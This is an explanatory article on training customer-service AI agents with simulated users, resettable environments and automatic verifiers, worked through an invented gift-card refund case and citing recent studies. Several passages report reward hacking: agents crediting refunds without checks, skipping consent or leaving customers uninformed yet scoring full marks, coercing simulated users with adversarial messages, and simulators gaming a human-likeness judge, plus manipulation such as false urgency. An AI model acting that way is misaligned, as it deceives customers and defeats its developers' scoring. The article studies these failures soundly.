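# Training AI agents with simulated users and automatically scored environments

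## How simulated users and automatic scoring produce training data

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can operate software as well as write text. A customer-service agent, for example, can look up an order and issue a refund. Developers can train such an agent without human customers by having a second language model, the user simulator, write the customer's side of the conversation. The agent works in a copy of the shop's software that developers can reset, and when the conversation ends, a program checks the result and scores it. Thousands of these scored conversations become training data. People still write the shop's rules and usually design or review the tasks, but they don't have to take part in the conversations or watch them.

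### One attempt, from first message to score

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop used a gift card to buy a jacket in size L ($80) and a belt ($20). Both items, which make up order 481, have arrived. The customer wants the jacket in size M, but that size is out of stock. On learning this, the customer will accept a refund for the jacket only. Under its service rules, the shop refunds only to the original payment method and requires the customer's explicit consent before any change.

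Training depends on keeping these facts in separate places. The customer's wish and the fallback they would accept go into the user brief, which the simulator reads and the agent never sees. The order record and the stock count are in the environment, the software that the agent acts on. The agent's own instructions contain the service rules and a list of tools. The agent therefore has to ask the customer what they would settle for, and check the stock count to find out whether the shop has size M. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, treat this need to get information from the user as a basic difference from simpler tool use, where the whole request arrives at the start.

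The attempt begins with a reset, which loads the shop's database with order 481 delivered and no jackets in size M. The simulator opens with a message that the jacket is too big and a medium would be better. Before replying, the agent makes two tool calls. A tool call is a short structured request, typically a function name with its arguments, which the surrounding software executes. The first returns the order record and the second returns a stock count of zero. The agent then writes that size M is out of stock and offers $80 back on the gift card. Here the fallback in the brief comes into play, and the simulator writes an explicit yes, for the jacket only. The agent sends the refund call, the environment changes the records, the agent confirms, and the simulator ends the conversation. Last comes the verifier, the program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. It compares the database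 with the final state that the task requires:

| Record | At the start | Required at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket, size L | delivered | refunded |
| Belt | delivered | delivered |
| Gift card balance | $0 | $80 |
| Jackets in size M | 0 in stock | 0 in stock |

All four rows match, so the reward (the number that training tries to increase) is 1. If the agent had refunded the whole order, the belt's row would differ, the card would hold $100, and the reward would be 0.

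The full record of the attempt is called its trajectory. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write trajectories as chains in *MUA-RL*. In a simplified version of their notation, this one is u₁ → t₁ → d₁ → t₂ → d₂ → m₁, then u₂ → t₃ → d₃ → m₂. Each u is a message from the user, t a tool call, d the database's response and m a message from the agent. The agent chooses only the t's and m's, including how many tool calls to make before it replies.

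The simulator, environment and verifier each contribute something different to training. The simulator provides the conversation. Without it, the agent would get the whole request at once and have no reason to ask about a refund. The environment carries out the agent's actions, so if the agent refunds the wrong card, the money goes to that card and later lookups show it. The verifier scores each attempt, which separates the attempts worth repeating from the rest.

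### From scores to a better agent

A single scored attempt provides little to learn from, so developers run the same task several times from the same starting state and use the differences between the results. They can train the agent to imitate the successful attempts, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can also pair a success with a failure for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such preference pairs, or compare each attempt's score with its group's average, as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does. The agent should learn only from its own part of the record, so Zhao and colleagues mask the user's messages and the tool results when they compute the training update. Otherwise, the agent would also learn to write like a customer.

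Gao and colleagues state the goal of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error kind of training, as a formula. In outline, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(s_T)],

where s_T is the state when the conversation ends, R is the score for that state, and E is an average over tasks and over the conversations that this agent and this simulator might produce together. Every step before the last earns zero. The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Training changes θ and leaves the simulator as it is, so the best agent by this measure is the one that does best with that particular simulator.

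This kind of training can produce large gains. Gao and colleagues tested an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tests. Before this training, the model solved 28.5% of the tasks on a single try. It solved 85.4% after imitating generated conversations that a checking model had accepted, and 95.6% after reinforcement learning with an executable check. A language model also played the customer in the test, so these figures measure how well the model serves simulated customers.

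### What the score verifies

Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program computes it by running a check, such as a database comparison or a set of unit tests, without asking a person or a model for an opinion. A reward can be verifiable even when the customer is simulated because, as Lin and Tomlin (2025) point out in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, the model playing the user need not be the one that scores the interaction. In the shop example, the simulated customer might thank the agent warmly, but the reward would still be 0 if the $80 had gone to a credit card.

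The check establishes only that the attempt started in one state and ended in another. An agent that refunds the jacket first and asks for consent afterwards leaves the same database as one that follows the rule, so both score 1. The agent's statements to the user may also go unscored. In their training runs, Zhao and colleagues removed a requirement that the agent tell the user certain facts, because they found that it interfered with learning correct tool use. That may well be a sensible tradeoff, but it means that an agent could get full marks while leaving the customer uninformed.

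The agent can also be penalized for the simulated customer's mistakes, even when the check judges the state correctly. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, for instance to change a setting when the agent asks. Gao and colleagues found that an unmodified open model in the customer's role sometimes ignored the agent's instructions and used irrelevant tools. The task then failed, and the agent received a zero for correct work. Reinforcement learning with this simulator lowered the agent's success rate from 85.4% to 75.6%. When they first fine-tuned the simulator for the customer's role, training raised the same starting model's success rate to the 95.6% above.

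The automatic score often disagrees with customers' own judgment of whether the agent succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the simulated user's place on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and asked them afterwards whether the agent had completed the task. The participants judged 33% of the conversations with reward 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of those with reward 0 successful. Not all of this disagreement comes from verifier errors. A customer may count a correct refusal as a failure or be pleased with a refund that broke the rules, and some of τ-bench's tasks contain known errors. Still, a gap this wide is a good reason not to treat the reward as a measure of customer satisfaction.

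Any gap between the check and the intended task makes reward hacking possible, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. If the verifier checked only the gift card balance, an agent could credit $80 immediately, without looking up the stock or asking anything, and training would reinforce this behavior because it scored well. An agent could also exploit the simulated user. Lin and Tomlin expect that if some adversarial message can coerce the simulated user into cooperating, reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will find it. Zhao and colleagues argue that rewarding only the outcome, with a 0 or 1, reduces the risk of reward hacking because well-formed tool calls earn nothing by themselves. This seems right, but it makes the reward depend entirely on the outcome check. Many realistic goals have no such check, so *CM2* (2026), a training method for tool-using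 agents, instead uses a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each turn.

### Why simulated users replace people

Reinforcement learning needs new conversations. A customer's second message depends on the agent's first, so a stored transcript stops being useful once the agent writes something different, and the agent keeps changing as it trains. The main obstacle to using people as the customers is the number of conversations required. Zhao and colleagues trained on 165 τ-bench tasks for 25 rounds with 8 attempts at each, or 33,000 conversations. If each conversation took five minutes, the full set would have taken human customers 2,750 hours. The study by Zhou and colleagues, which was large for research with human participants, collected 495 conversations, fewer than the 512 attempts in a single batch of Gao and colleagues' best training runs on airline tasks.

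Simulation costs money. Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard lists costs from $6.80 to $1,135 for one run through the retail tasks, depending on the agent's model, though those models date from early 2025 or before. Training costs more, and *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports about 100 hours on four high-end graphics processors for each trained version of a fairly small model. But conversations between programs can run in parallel and at any hour.

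Repeatability matters as much as price. A reset restores order 481 exactly, and the simulator can reuse the same brief, so two versions of an agent can face the same case. A person who has already argued about the jacket can't repeat the conversation as if it were new. The simulator's wording still varies between runs, however, and changing the model that plays the user effectively changes the test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, reports that one agent's score on retail tasks rose from 57.0 to 80.7 when only the simulator changed.

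The reasons for using a simulated shop instead of a real one are similar. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites cost, safety, privacy and the impossibility of replaying real events. An agent early in training will send many refunds to the wrong place, so it should work on a copy of the database.

### Where the method came from

Simulated users predate today's language models. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, trace them back to 1997. Early versions predicted the user's next move only from the system's last one, so their moves could stop fitting the user's goal. The 2016 simulator, which booked cinema tickets, avoided this by drawing a goal at the start of each conversation and keeping a stack of things still to say or ask. The goal combined constraints, such as the film and the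 number of people, with questions the user needed answered. Hand-written rules chose each move, and templates or a small neural network turned it into a sentence. A conversation counted as a success if, by the end, the agent had answered the questions and booked the right tickets. If no showing met the constraints, it counted as a failure even if the agent correctly reported this. Li, Lipton and colleagues also warned that agents could easily learn the loopholes of a simulator built from data, which would make their success rates misleadingly high.

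The environment side has a separate origin in games and robotics. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave researchers a common interface with two central commands. Reset puts the environment in a starting state and returns a first observation. Step carries out one action and returns the next observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Customer service fits this interface, since the observation after a tool call is its result and the observation after a message is the customer's reply. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor, which separates two endings that the original did not clearly distinguish. An episode terminates when it reaches a final state, such as a finished or failed task, and is truncated when it runs out of time, such as when a conversation hits a turn limit.

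τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used combination of a language-model user, working tools and a check of the final database. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with an instruction for the simulated customer, a database and a set of service rules. Its makers built it as a test, but the same parts can train an agent, and from 2025 researchers used them that way. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) names two systems from that year: SWEET-RL, which trained collaborative agents against a simulated human, and UserRL, which spread training over a suite of gym environments. In August 2025 Zhao and colleagues published MUA-RL, which trained on τ-bench's own tasks. Ready-made tasks soon ran short, since τ²-bench offers only 178 for training, and Gao and colleagues had language models generate new ones, each with its own executable checker. More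 recently *MIMESIS* (2026) has turned to the simulators, training them to serve as environments for agents.

### The decisions a builder faces

- Which users should the simulator play, and what should each brief contain?
- What evidence would show that these users behave enough like people?
- Which software and tasks should the agent practise on, and how will each attempt start from the same state?
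- What will the verifier inspect, and which wrong attempts could still pass?
- Should the scores select examples to imitate, form preference pairs, drive reinforcement learning or lead to corrections?
- Which tasks, simulators and people should stay out of training, for the final test?

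## Making a language model play many different users

The simplest user simulator is an ordinary chat model prompted to play a customer. It needs no extra training, and creating a new customer only requires writing a new user brief. But chat models are trained to be helpful assistants, so they play customers who are unusually easy to deal with. Builders can counter this by writing careful briefs and deliberately varying how the users behave, or by training a model specifically to play the customer.

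### Writing the brief

A brief needs a goal, the facts that the user knows, the facts to hold back and the condition for releasing each one, a manner, and a rule for stopping. For order 481 it could read as follows:

| Part | Text that the simulator reads |
|---|---|
| Goal | Your new jacket is too big. You want to exchange it for size M and keep the belt that came with it. |
| Known facts | The order number is 481. Both items have arrived. You paid with a gift card. You don't know whether the shop has size M. |
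| Held back | Give the order number and payment method only if the agent asks. Once the agent has told you that size M is out of stock, you will accept a refund for the jacket. Don't mention a refund before then. |
| Limits | Say yes only to a refund of the jacket alone. Turn down store credit, other products and a refund of the whole order. |
| Manner | You are friendly but busy. Write one or two short sentences at a time. |
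| Stopping rule | End the conversation when the agent confirms the refund or says that it can't help. Never end it while the agent is waiting for your answer. |

Without the condition on the refund, a chat model is likely to reveal the fallback immediately by asking for a medium "or a refund if you're out". The line about stock makes the simulator less likely to invent an answer, and the limits make it less likely to agree to whatever the agent proposes.

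*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that people delegate to an agent, restricts the user's role even further. Its simulator holds a short list of hidden items for each task (268 items across 199 tasks), answers direct questions from that list and declines all others. The agent therefore can't get the user to tell it something it should look up itself. Tight limits seem to reduce errors. According to *MultiVerse*, τ²-bench found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulator inherited from τ-bench, but in only 16% of those in its new telecom tasks, and attributes the drop to constraints on the user's behavior.

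The software around the simulator can enforce part of the brief. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a business-workflow sandbox that replays a stored first message word for word. After that, the simulator receives only the messages between user and agent, without tool calls, tool results or the agent's reasoning. This matters for order 481 because a simulator that saw the stock count of zero could bring up the refund before the agent had reported anything. The conversation stops when the agent ends it or after ten follow-up messages. The stored opening makes runs easier to compare, but it also means that every agent gets the same first message.

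Builders can also test which model plays the customer best. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark in the τ-bench family, compared three open models in the customer's role, each talking to several agents, one of them deliberately weak. It counted errors such as invented facts, broken instructions and information given away too early, and separately counted those serious enough to change the result. It also checked that the chosen simulator didn't make fewer errors when the agent ran on the same model.

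### Keeping the simulator on its goal

Even with a good brief, a simulated user can stop following it as the conversation goes on. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, give the example of a simulated customer who accepts a refund in store credit although the brief rules it out. They read about 50 conversations in which two small open models played the user, and sorted the failures. In 33% of the failures, the simulator mixed up parts of the goal, for instance by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23% it contradicted its brief, sometimes by inventing credit card details. In another 21% the conversation ended too early or never ended. In the rest, the simulator ran out of turns or focused on one part of the goal and neglected the others. If the simulated customer with order 481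 returned the belt as well, an agent that did what the customer asked could not reach the required final state.

Their remedy is to track the state of the user's goal turn by turn. A language model first splits the brief into small parts and assigns each to one of five categories: task objective, requirement, preference, user profile or user policy (a rule about how this user behaves). After every exchange, a model updates the status of each part. Objectives and requirements start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete, where "attempted" means that the user did enough but something outside their control got in the way. Profile and policy items start as aligned and switch permanently to misaligned after one lapse. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned when the user expresses them. Just after the agent reports that size M is out of stock, the goal state for order 481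 might be:

| Part of the goal | Category | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the jacket for size M | task objective | attempted |
| Get a refund for the jacket | task objective | incomplete |
| Leave the belt out of the refund | requirement | incomplete |
| Paid with a gift card | user profile | aligned |
| No mention of a refund before the agent reports the shortage | user policy | aligned |

An ordinary simulator writes its next message from the conversation so far, which starts with the brief, uᵢ = U(Cᵢ₋₁). With tracking, it also gets the latest goal state, uᵢ = U(Cᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₋₁). The table would show that the exchange is no longer possible and the refund is still open.

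Tracking raised the average success rate across the five categories by up to 5.4 percentage points, but on a set of harder booking tasks, Gemma 3 27B fell from 83.0% to 73.9%. Tracking also takes a lot of compute, because a large model has to re-judge every part after every turn. Mehri and colleagues therefore used tracking to generate 1,000 conversations with written reasoning about the goal, and fine-tuned small models on them. They then applied GRPO with a reward that adds 0.5 for each of the five categories that a message satisfies. The trained simulators don't need a tracker, and the largest gain over plain prompting was 14.1 points.

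Keeping the simulated user in character remained difficult. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the trained Llama model completed or properly attempted 98.9% of its task objectives but followed only 47.4% of its behavioral rules. The second figure is low partly because the scoring is strict, with a single lapse counting as a failure for the whole conversation. The model that judged these rules also agreed with human annotators only 72.7% of the time. Even so, a builder who writes "you are a private person" into a simulated user's brief shouldn't assume that it will act like one.

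### Making the users differ

An agent that practises only with cooperative customers can learn habits that fail with other customers. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on conversations with cooperative users only. The model succeeded in 91.6% of conversations with cooperative users, but in only 61.2% when the user also asked for services the agent couldn't provide. Training on data that included difficult users raised the success rate with users who made such requests to 85.7%, without lowering the rate with cooperative users.

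The easiest way to vary simulated users is to give the model a persona, a short description such as "a retired teacher who distrusts websites". Personas have a limited effect. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had a language model write ten personas for each retail task and scored the resulting conversations with a classifier trained to tell people from the default simulator. With personas, the average probability of "human" rose from 0.11 to 0.29, while real people scored 0.95. A persona describes the customer, but the model still has to work out how such a person would type.

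Profiles drawn from real conversations avoid some of this guesswork. RealUserSim, which Ming Zhu and colleagues released in 2026, takes its users from records of real people talking to chatbots. The version that Chopra and colleagues used contains 600 conversations by 460 people in 72 subject areas, each with a description of the person's problem. These profiles combine traits that occur together in real people, which invented profiles may not. But they describe people who chat with an AI system about anything, and shop customers may write differently.

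A builder could instead write the difficulty into the brief directly, for example "you are impatient". RealUserSim documented a problem with this, called directive amplification. As *MIMESIS* summarizes it, hand-written directives lead to exaggerated behavior that also varies with the underlying model. This is probably because the directive stays in the prompt at every turn, and a model trained to follow instructions acts on it in every message. An impatient person may show it once, after a long wait, whereas the simulated one can be impatient from the greeting onwards. Swapping the model behind the simulator could then change a task's difficulty even if the brief stays the same.

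Shim and colleagues reduce this problem by tying difficult behavior to events and giving it to separate modules. Their users can:

- ask for services that no tool supports;
- wander off into unrelated topics, and complain if the agent ignores them;
- become angry when the agent reports a failure, or still hasn't solved the problem after getting all the information it needs;
- send very short messages, or messages cut off in the middle.

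The chance of an angry outburst grows with each provocation, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical. To produce short messages, a model rewrites the cooperative version in the style of examples from real chat records.

In one comparison on booking tasks, the simulated users both wandered off topic and sent incomplete messages. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time when only the prompt described this behavior, and 76.1% of the time with these modules. Missing facts don't explain the gap, because both kinds of simulator conveyed all the necessary information on the first attempt in about 98% of conversations. Nine annotators also judged the modular version more realistic in roughly 70% of comparisons. However, the designers chose the four behaviors, and the method doesn't set how often each should occur.

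### Searching for behavior instead of writing it

Chopra and colleagues let human data decide which behaviors to include. They search for a program that reads a task and writes N "persona policies", each a short text about how to communicate. The software appends one of these to the benchmark's usual user prompt and leaves the task alone. The search works as follows:

1. The current program writes a set of persona policies for several tasks, and a simulator plays each one in a full conversation with a fixed agent.
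2. Software reduces the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, including words per message, how early the user gives identifying details, and how often they push back or show emotion.
3. The program gets a score for how human these numbers look and how much of the human range they cover.
4. A language model reads the score and a critique of the best and worst conversations, then edits the program's code, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

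The score is M = λₕH + λ_bB, with weights that add up to 1. H is the average probability of "human" from the classifier. B, the coverage, compares the cloud of simulated users with the cloud of real ones:

B = max(0, 1 − min(1, err / 2d)).

Here d is the average distance between two real users. The error, err, is the average distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one plus the average distance from each simulated user to the nearest real one. The first term grows if all the simulated users are alike, and the second grows if some of them behave unlike anyone in the data. The second term also guards against programs that fool the classifier with strange behavior.

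On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the search raised human-likeness to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60, close to the 0.61 for real people. A blind test is more persuasive evidence, since the search had optimized both of those numbers. Annotators judged 80.4% of the simulated users from the search to be human, compared with 46.5% of those from the default simulator. The test was small, with 16 annotators and 87 conversations.

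The successful programs replaced the first version's adjectives, such as "terse", with specific instructions, such as "answer only one requested field at a time" or to leave the order number out of the first message. A search that started from purely polite, patient and trusting users arrived at a similar range of behavior, which suggests that the friction came from the human data. The method's main limit is that it needs human conversations in the same domain. For the retail and airline tasks, Chopra and colleagues could use conversations that Zhou and colleagues had already collected.

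### Difficult but still solvable

A difficult customer is useful for training only if a good agent could still succeed. The safest rule is to vary how the customer communicates while keeping the facts, the environment and the required final state the same. With order 481, the customer may write "jacket too big", give the order number only after being asked twice, and complain about the delay. But if the customer never accepts the refund, every attempt fails.

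Random variation can cross this line, so Shim and colleagues add checks. One module splits the goal into pieces of information and records which ones the user has conveyed. If the simulator tries to end the conversation early, it must still convey the missing pieces. If a message is cut off halfway, the module counts the lost part as not conveyed. Another module prevents the conversation from ending while the agent still has to act or is waiting for confirmation. After the conversation, a model checks that the user conveyed everything, and the system regenerates the conversation if not.

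The customer could make an impossible request, such as asking for a phone call when size M comes back, which no tool can arrange. This makes the task harder without changing any row that the verifier compares, as long as the customer accepts a refusal. Difficult users can also push an agent towards the right answer for the wrong reason. Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks whose correct solution was a transfer to a human employee, because agents under pressure transferred far too many conversations anyway.

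### Why assistant models make poor users

Even careful prompting works against the model's training. Lin and Tomlin point out that a chat model playing a student understands any explanation immediately, and one playing a patient tells the doctor every relevant symptom. It also remembers everything in the conversation, unlike people. Instructions such as "don't say X unless asked" fix one problem at a time, and Lin and Tomlin doubt that anyone can write enough of them. Their doubt seems fair for open-ended tutoring or medicine. But a refund involves far fewer hidden facts, and a brief like the one above can list them all.

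Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, showed how easily a model playing a user falls back into acting like an assistant. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed to ask wouldn't know the answer, but GPT-4o in the user's role tried to give one about 61% of the time. It also almost never ended a conversation where the real user had. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two of six measures, and the researchers concluded that better assistants can make worse simulated users.

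Newer results support this for style but not for role-playing in general. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compared the statistics of simulated messages with those of real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Prompted Gemma 3 models scored 0.59 with 4 billion parameters and 0.51 with 27 billion. However, *MIMESIS* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9 on the SOUL-Index, a set of 23 simulation tasks that includes social situations and role play, while the best trained simulator already released by other groups scored 58.8.

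### UserLM: predicting the human's next message

Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages in a conversation instead of the assistant's replies. They trained it on about 344,000 deduplicated English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarized each conversation as a general intent, such as getting help with a program. A conversation with K user messages gave K + 1 training examples. In the first, the model is given only the intent and produces the user's opening message. In later examples, it is given the conversation so far and produces the user's next message, except in the last, where the correct output is a special token that ends the conversation.

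The simulator needs an intent to direct it to a particular task, but if the intent includes every detail, the simulator merely copies it. UserLM starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to be an assistant, because base models predicted human messages better than assistant models did after the same training.

UserLM-8b, the larger of two versions, tried to answer its own question in only 6% of the multiple-choice tests. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 with a GPT-4o user to 57.4 with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues read the lower score as a more realistic estimate of the assistant's ability. But the score may also have fallen because UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the required information, roughly 10 points less than the GPT-based users, and often added demands that weren't in the intent, such as a particular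 name for a function. A real user might do the same, but if the unit tests expect a different name, the assistant fails for doing what the user asked.

### Turing-RL: rewarding messages that pass as human

Predicting the exact next message has a drawback, because a person could have said many other things in the same situation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward any message that could pass for the real person's. They first fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on real messages, each with a generated explanation of why the user might have written it. In the reinforcement learning stage, called Turing-RL, the model writes four candidate messages for each situation. A much larger model compares each with the real message, given the person's earlier messages, and assigns a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the human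 one) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A generated message that the judge can't tell from the real one scores 4 and earns a reward of 0.5. The reward is capped, so scores above 5 earn no more than a 5 does. Without the cap, the model can learn to produce messages that the judge rates as more human than real human messages. Wang and colleagues saw this form of reward hacking in early experiments.

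They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from pairs. On chatbot conversations, people chose the Turing-RL message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for messages from a model rewarded for similarity to the real one. On Reddit discussions, the two didn't differ significantly. A result above 50% isn't quite ideal, since the simulator may still be exaggerating what people take to be human. And because the reward doesn't check whether the simulator follows a user brief, a simulator trained this way could sound exactly like a customer but reveal the refund fallback in its first message.

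### UserLM-R1: thinking before answering

*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a simulator trained to play customers who are harder to pressure. The simulator is for conversations that the agent starts and in which the customer has to bargain or hold out. Despite the name, it isn't a version of UserLM.

Each user has a fixed profile of their background, personality and way of speaking, drawn from data about Reddit users' preferences. A second profile changes during the conversation and records the user's current concerns and levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. Before each message, the model writes private reasoning in which it works out what the agent is trying to achieve, reviews the user's concerns, plans a response, updates the four levels and adjusts the tone. The model learns this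 format through fine-tuning on generated examples. It is then trained using GRPO, with rule-based rewards for the correct format and judged rewards for consistency with the profile, quality of reasoning, agreement between reasoning and message, and resistance to manipulation.

The test set includes 220 situations with eleven kinds of manipulation, such as false urgency. With order 481, the agent might write that the store-credit offer expires in one minute. On the robustness measure, where lower is better, the plain Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 66.4. Letting that model reason before it answered lowered the score to 12.3, and UserLM-R1's training lowered it to 4.5. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which a builder can switch on in many models without any training. Real people sometimes fall for false urgency, so a simulated customer who never does is more a safeguard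 against manipulative agents than a faithful copy of a person.

### MIMESIS: combining the methods

*MIMESIS*, from Meta and two universities, combines several of these ideas in simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Training has three stages.

The first is UserLM's method on a larger scale. The model learns to predict the human's next message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections. This teaches it how people write, but chat records rarely show why a person wrote something.

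The second stage supplies some of those reasons. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations in which users reported why they sent a message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. These thoughts differ from the messages and are hard for language models to infer. MIMESIS learns from 2,155 such conversations to write a private thought before the public message. The agent sees only the message, but the thoughts can later help produce coaching notes for the agent.

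The third stage is reinforcement learning on the 23 SOUL tasks and on customer-support scenarios designed to bring out difficult behavior. To decide which behavior to include, the researchers had GPT-5.6 label uncooperative moments in the ThoughtTrace conversations and merge the labels into 13 types. The examples in this table are invented for order 481:

| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden evaluation criteria | Is annoyed that the refund takes a week, having never mentioned a deadline |
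| Incremental goalpost shifting | Asks for free return shipping once the agent has offered the refund |
| Clarification noncooperation | Answers "the recent one" when asked for the order number |
| Infeasibility persistence | Keeps asking for size M after hearing that there is none |
| Underspecified-then-blames | Writes "the jacket is wrong" and complains that the agent didn't know why |
| Abrupt intent switching | Drops the jacket and asks about a different order |
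| Artificial constraint stacking | Wants the refund, but not on the gift card |
| Fabricated or false premise | Says that the agent already promised a size M |
| Impatient low-signal pressure | Writes only "no, hurry up" |
| Unresolved thread abandonment | Leaves before agreeing to the refund |
| Self-contradiction | Wants to keep the belt, then talks as if it is going back too |
| Request overloading | Asks for an exchange, a size chart, a discount and a delivery date at once |
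| Belittling or entitled pressure | Calls the agent useless and demands special treatment |

Hidden evaluation criteria were the most common, at 40.7% of the instances counted. They are also the hardest to find in ordinary chat records because the user may never state them.

In each practice conversation, the simulator gets one of the 13 behaviors or, in a third of cases, no special behavior. It then talks to a support agent that doesn't change during training. A judge scores whether the behavior appeared (e), whether it came at suitable moments (p), how natural the conversation was (n) and whether it fit the facts and rules of the scenario (c). The reward is

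r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.0,

and it is cut in half if the simulator describes the behavior instead of showing it. The weight on timing addresses the exaggeration that hand-written directives cause, since a simulator that is rude in every message should lose points. The small weight on consistency is more of a concern. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a conversation with full marks for everything except consistency still earns 0.9. Constraint stacking, abandonment and self-contradiction could each make order 481 impossible to complete correctly, so a builder who uses such a simulator still needs a separate check that the task remained solvable.

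### Prompting or training

Prompting costs much less up front than training a model. Training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors. The first stage of MIMESIS took almost five days on 32 more powerful ones, and its reinforcement learning needed GPT-5.5 as a judge. But training is a one-time cost, and over tens of thousands of conversations a small trained model can be cheaper to run than a leading commercial model. UserLM-8b is also free to download.

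Prompted simulators are easier to control than those fine-tuned on human conversations. A brief can contain a condition such as "only after the agent reports the shortage", and a builder can change it in a minute. UserLM was trained on one-line intents without such conditions, so there is little reason to expect it to follow one. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues note that simulators fine-tuned only on human conversations are difficult to direct towards a particular task.

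Whether training makes a simulated user follow its instructions better depends on what the training rewards. Mehri and colleagues rewarded following the instructions and mostly succeeded, and the fine-tuned customer in Gao and colleagues' telecom tasks stopped spoiling the agent's correct work. UserLM-8b, which was trained only on human messages, had mixed results. It kept to its original purpose 95% of the time when the assistant suggested a different topic, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, but it added new demands far more often than GPT-4o did.

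The strongest argument for using human data is that it makes simulated users more realistic. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) tested simulated shoppers with a deliberately unhelpful agent. The prompted shopper stayed polite and patient, while one fine-tuned on human conversations showed frustration, as people do. A third shopper, which was not fine-tuned but received similar human conversations as examples in its prompt at every turn, also showed frustration. Builders who have some real conversations can therefore gain part of the realism without training a model.

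For tasks like order 481, where a program scores the final state, a capable model prompted with precise instructions is the better starting point, along with a check on the facts it discloses. A simulated customer who agrees to the wrong refund can make the reward wrong, while artificial-sounding dialogue makes the practice less varied. Training a simulator becomes more attractive when the agent must learn to handle confusion, annoyance or vague wishes, and the builder has enough human conversations to train the simulator on.

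## Checking simulated users against real people

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still be much easier for an agent to serve than a real customer. To check for this, developers have to let people attempt the same tasks with the same agent, then compare the conversations, the agent's success rates and the users' opinions of the agent. Several groups have done this, and one has also tested whether such comparisons catch a bad simulator.

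### How simulated customers behave differently

In the study that Zhou and colleagues ran on τ-bench, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, so apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the user's side. The researchers compared behavior on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What they counted | One difference |
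|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, variation, dashes | 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | UserLM-8b gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, people 2.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, and expressions of doubt or certainty | GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of messages, people in 7.3% |
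| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, people in 8.4% |

These counts come from word lists and text patterns, which are easy to check but crude. The last row covers all of the user's messages, so it includes changes of approach unrelated to an error by the agent.

Replacing a real person with a simulated user can change a conversation a lot. In one return task, the agent asked for the customer's name and ZIP code, and the order number if they had it. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

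Simulated users show the same habit outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips and meals, choosing gifts and learning a skill. People were more likely to work through the problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

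### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into one score from 0 to 100. For each behavior, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A measure scores 100 when simulated users and people have equal values. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, which scores 48. GPT-4o wrote almost no very short messages, which scores 7. D1 to D4 are the averages of these scores within each dimension.

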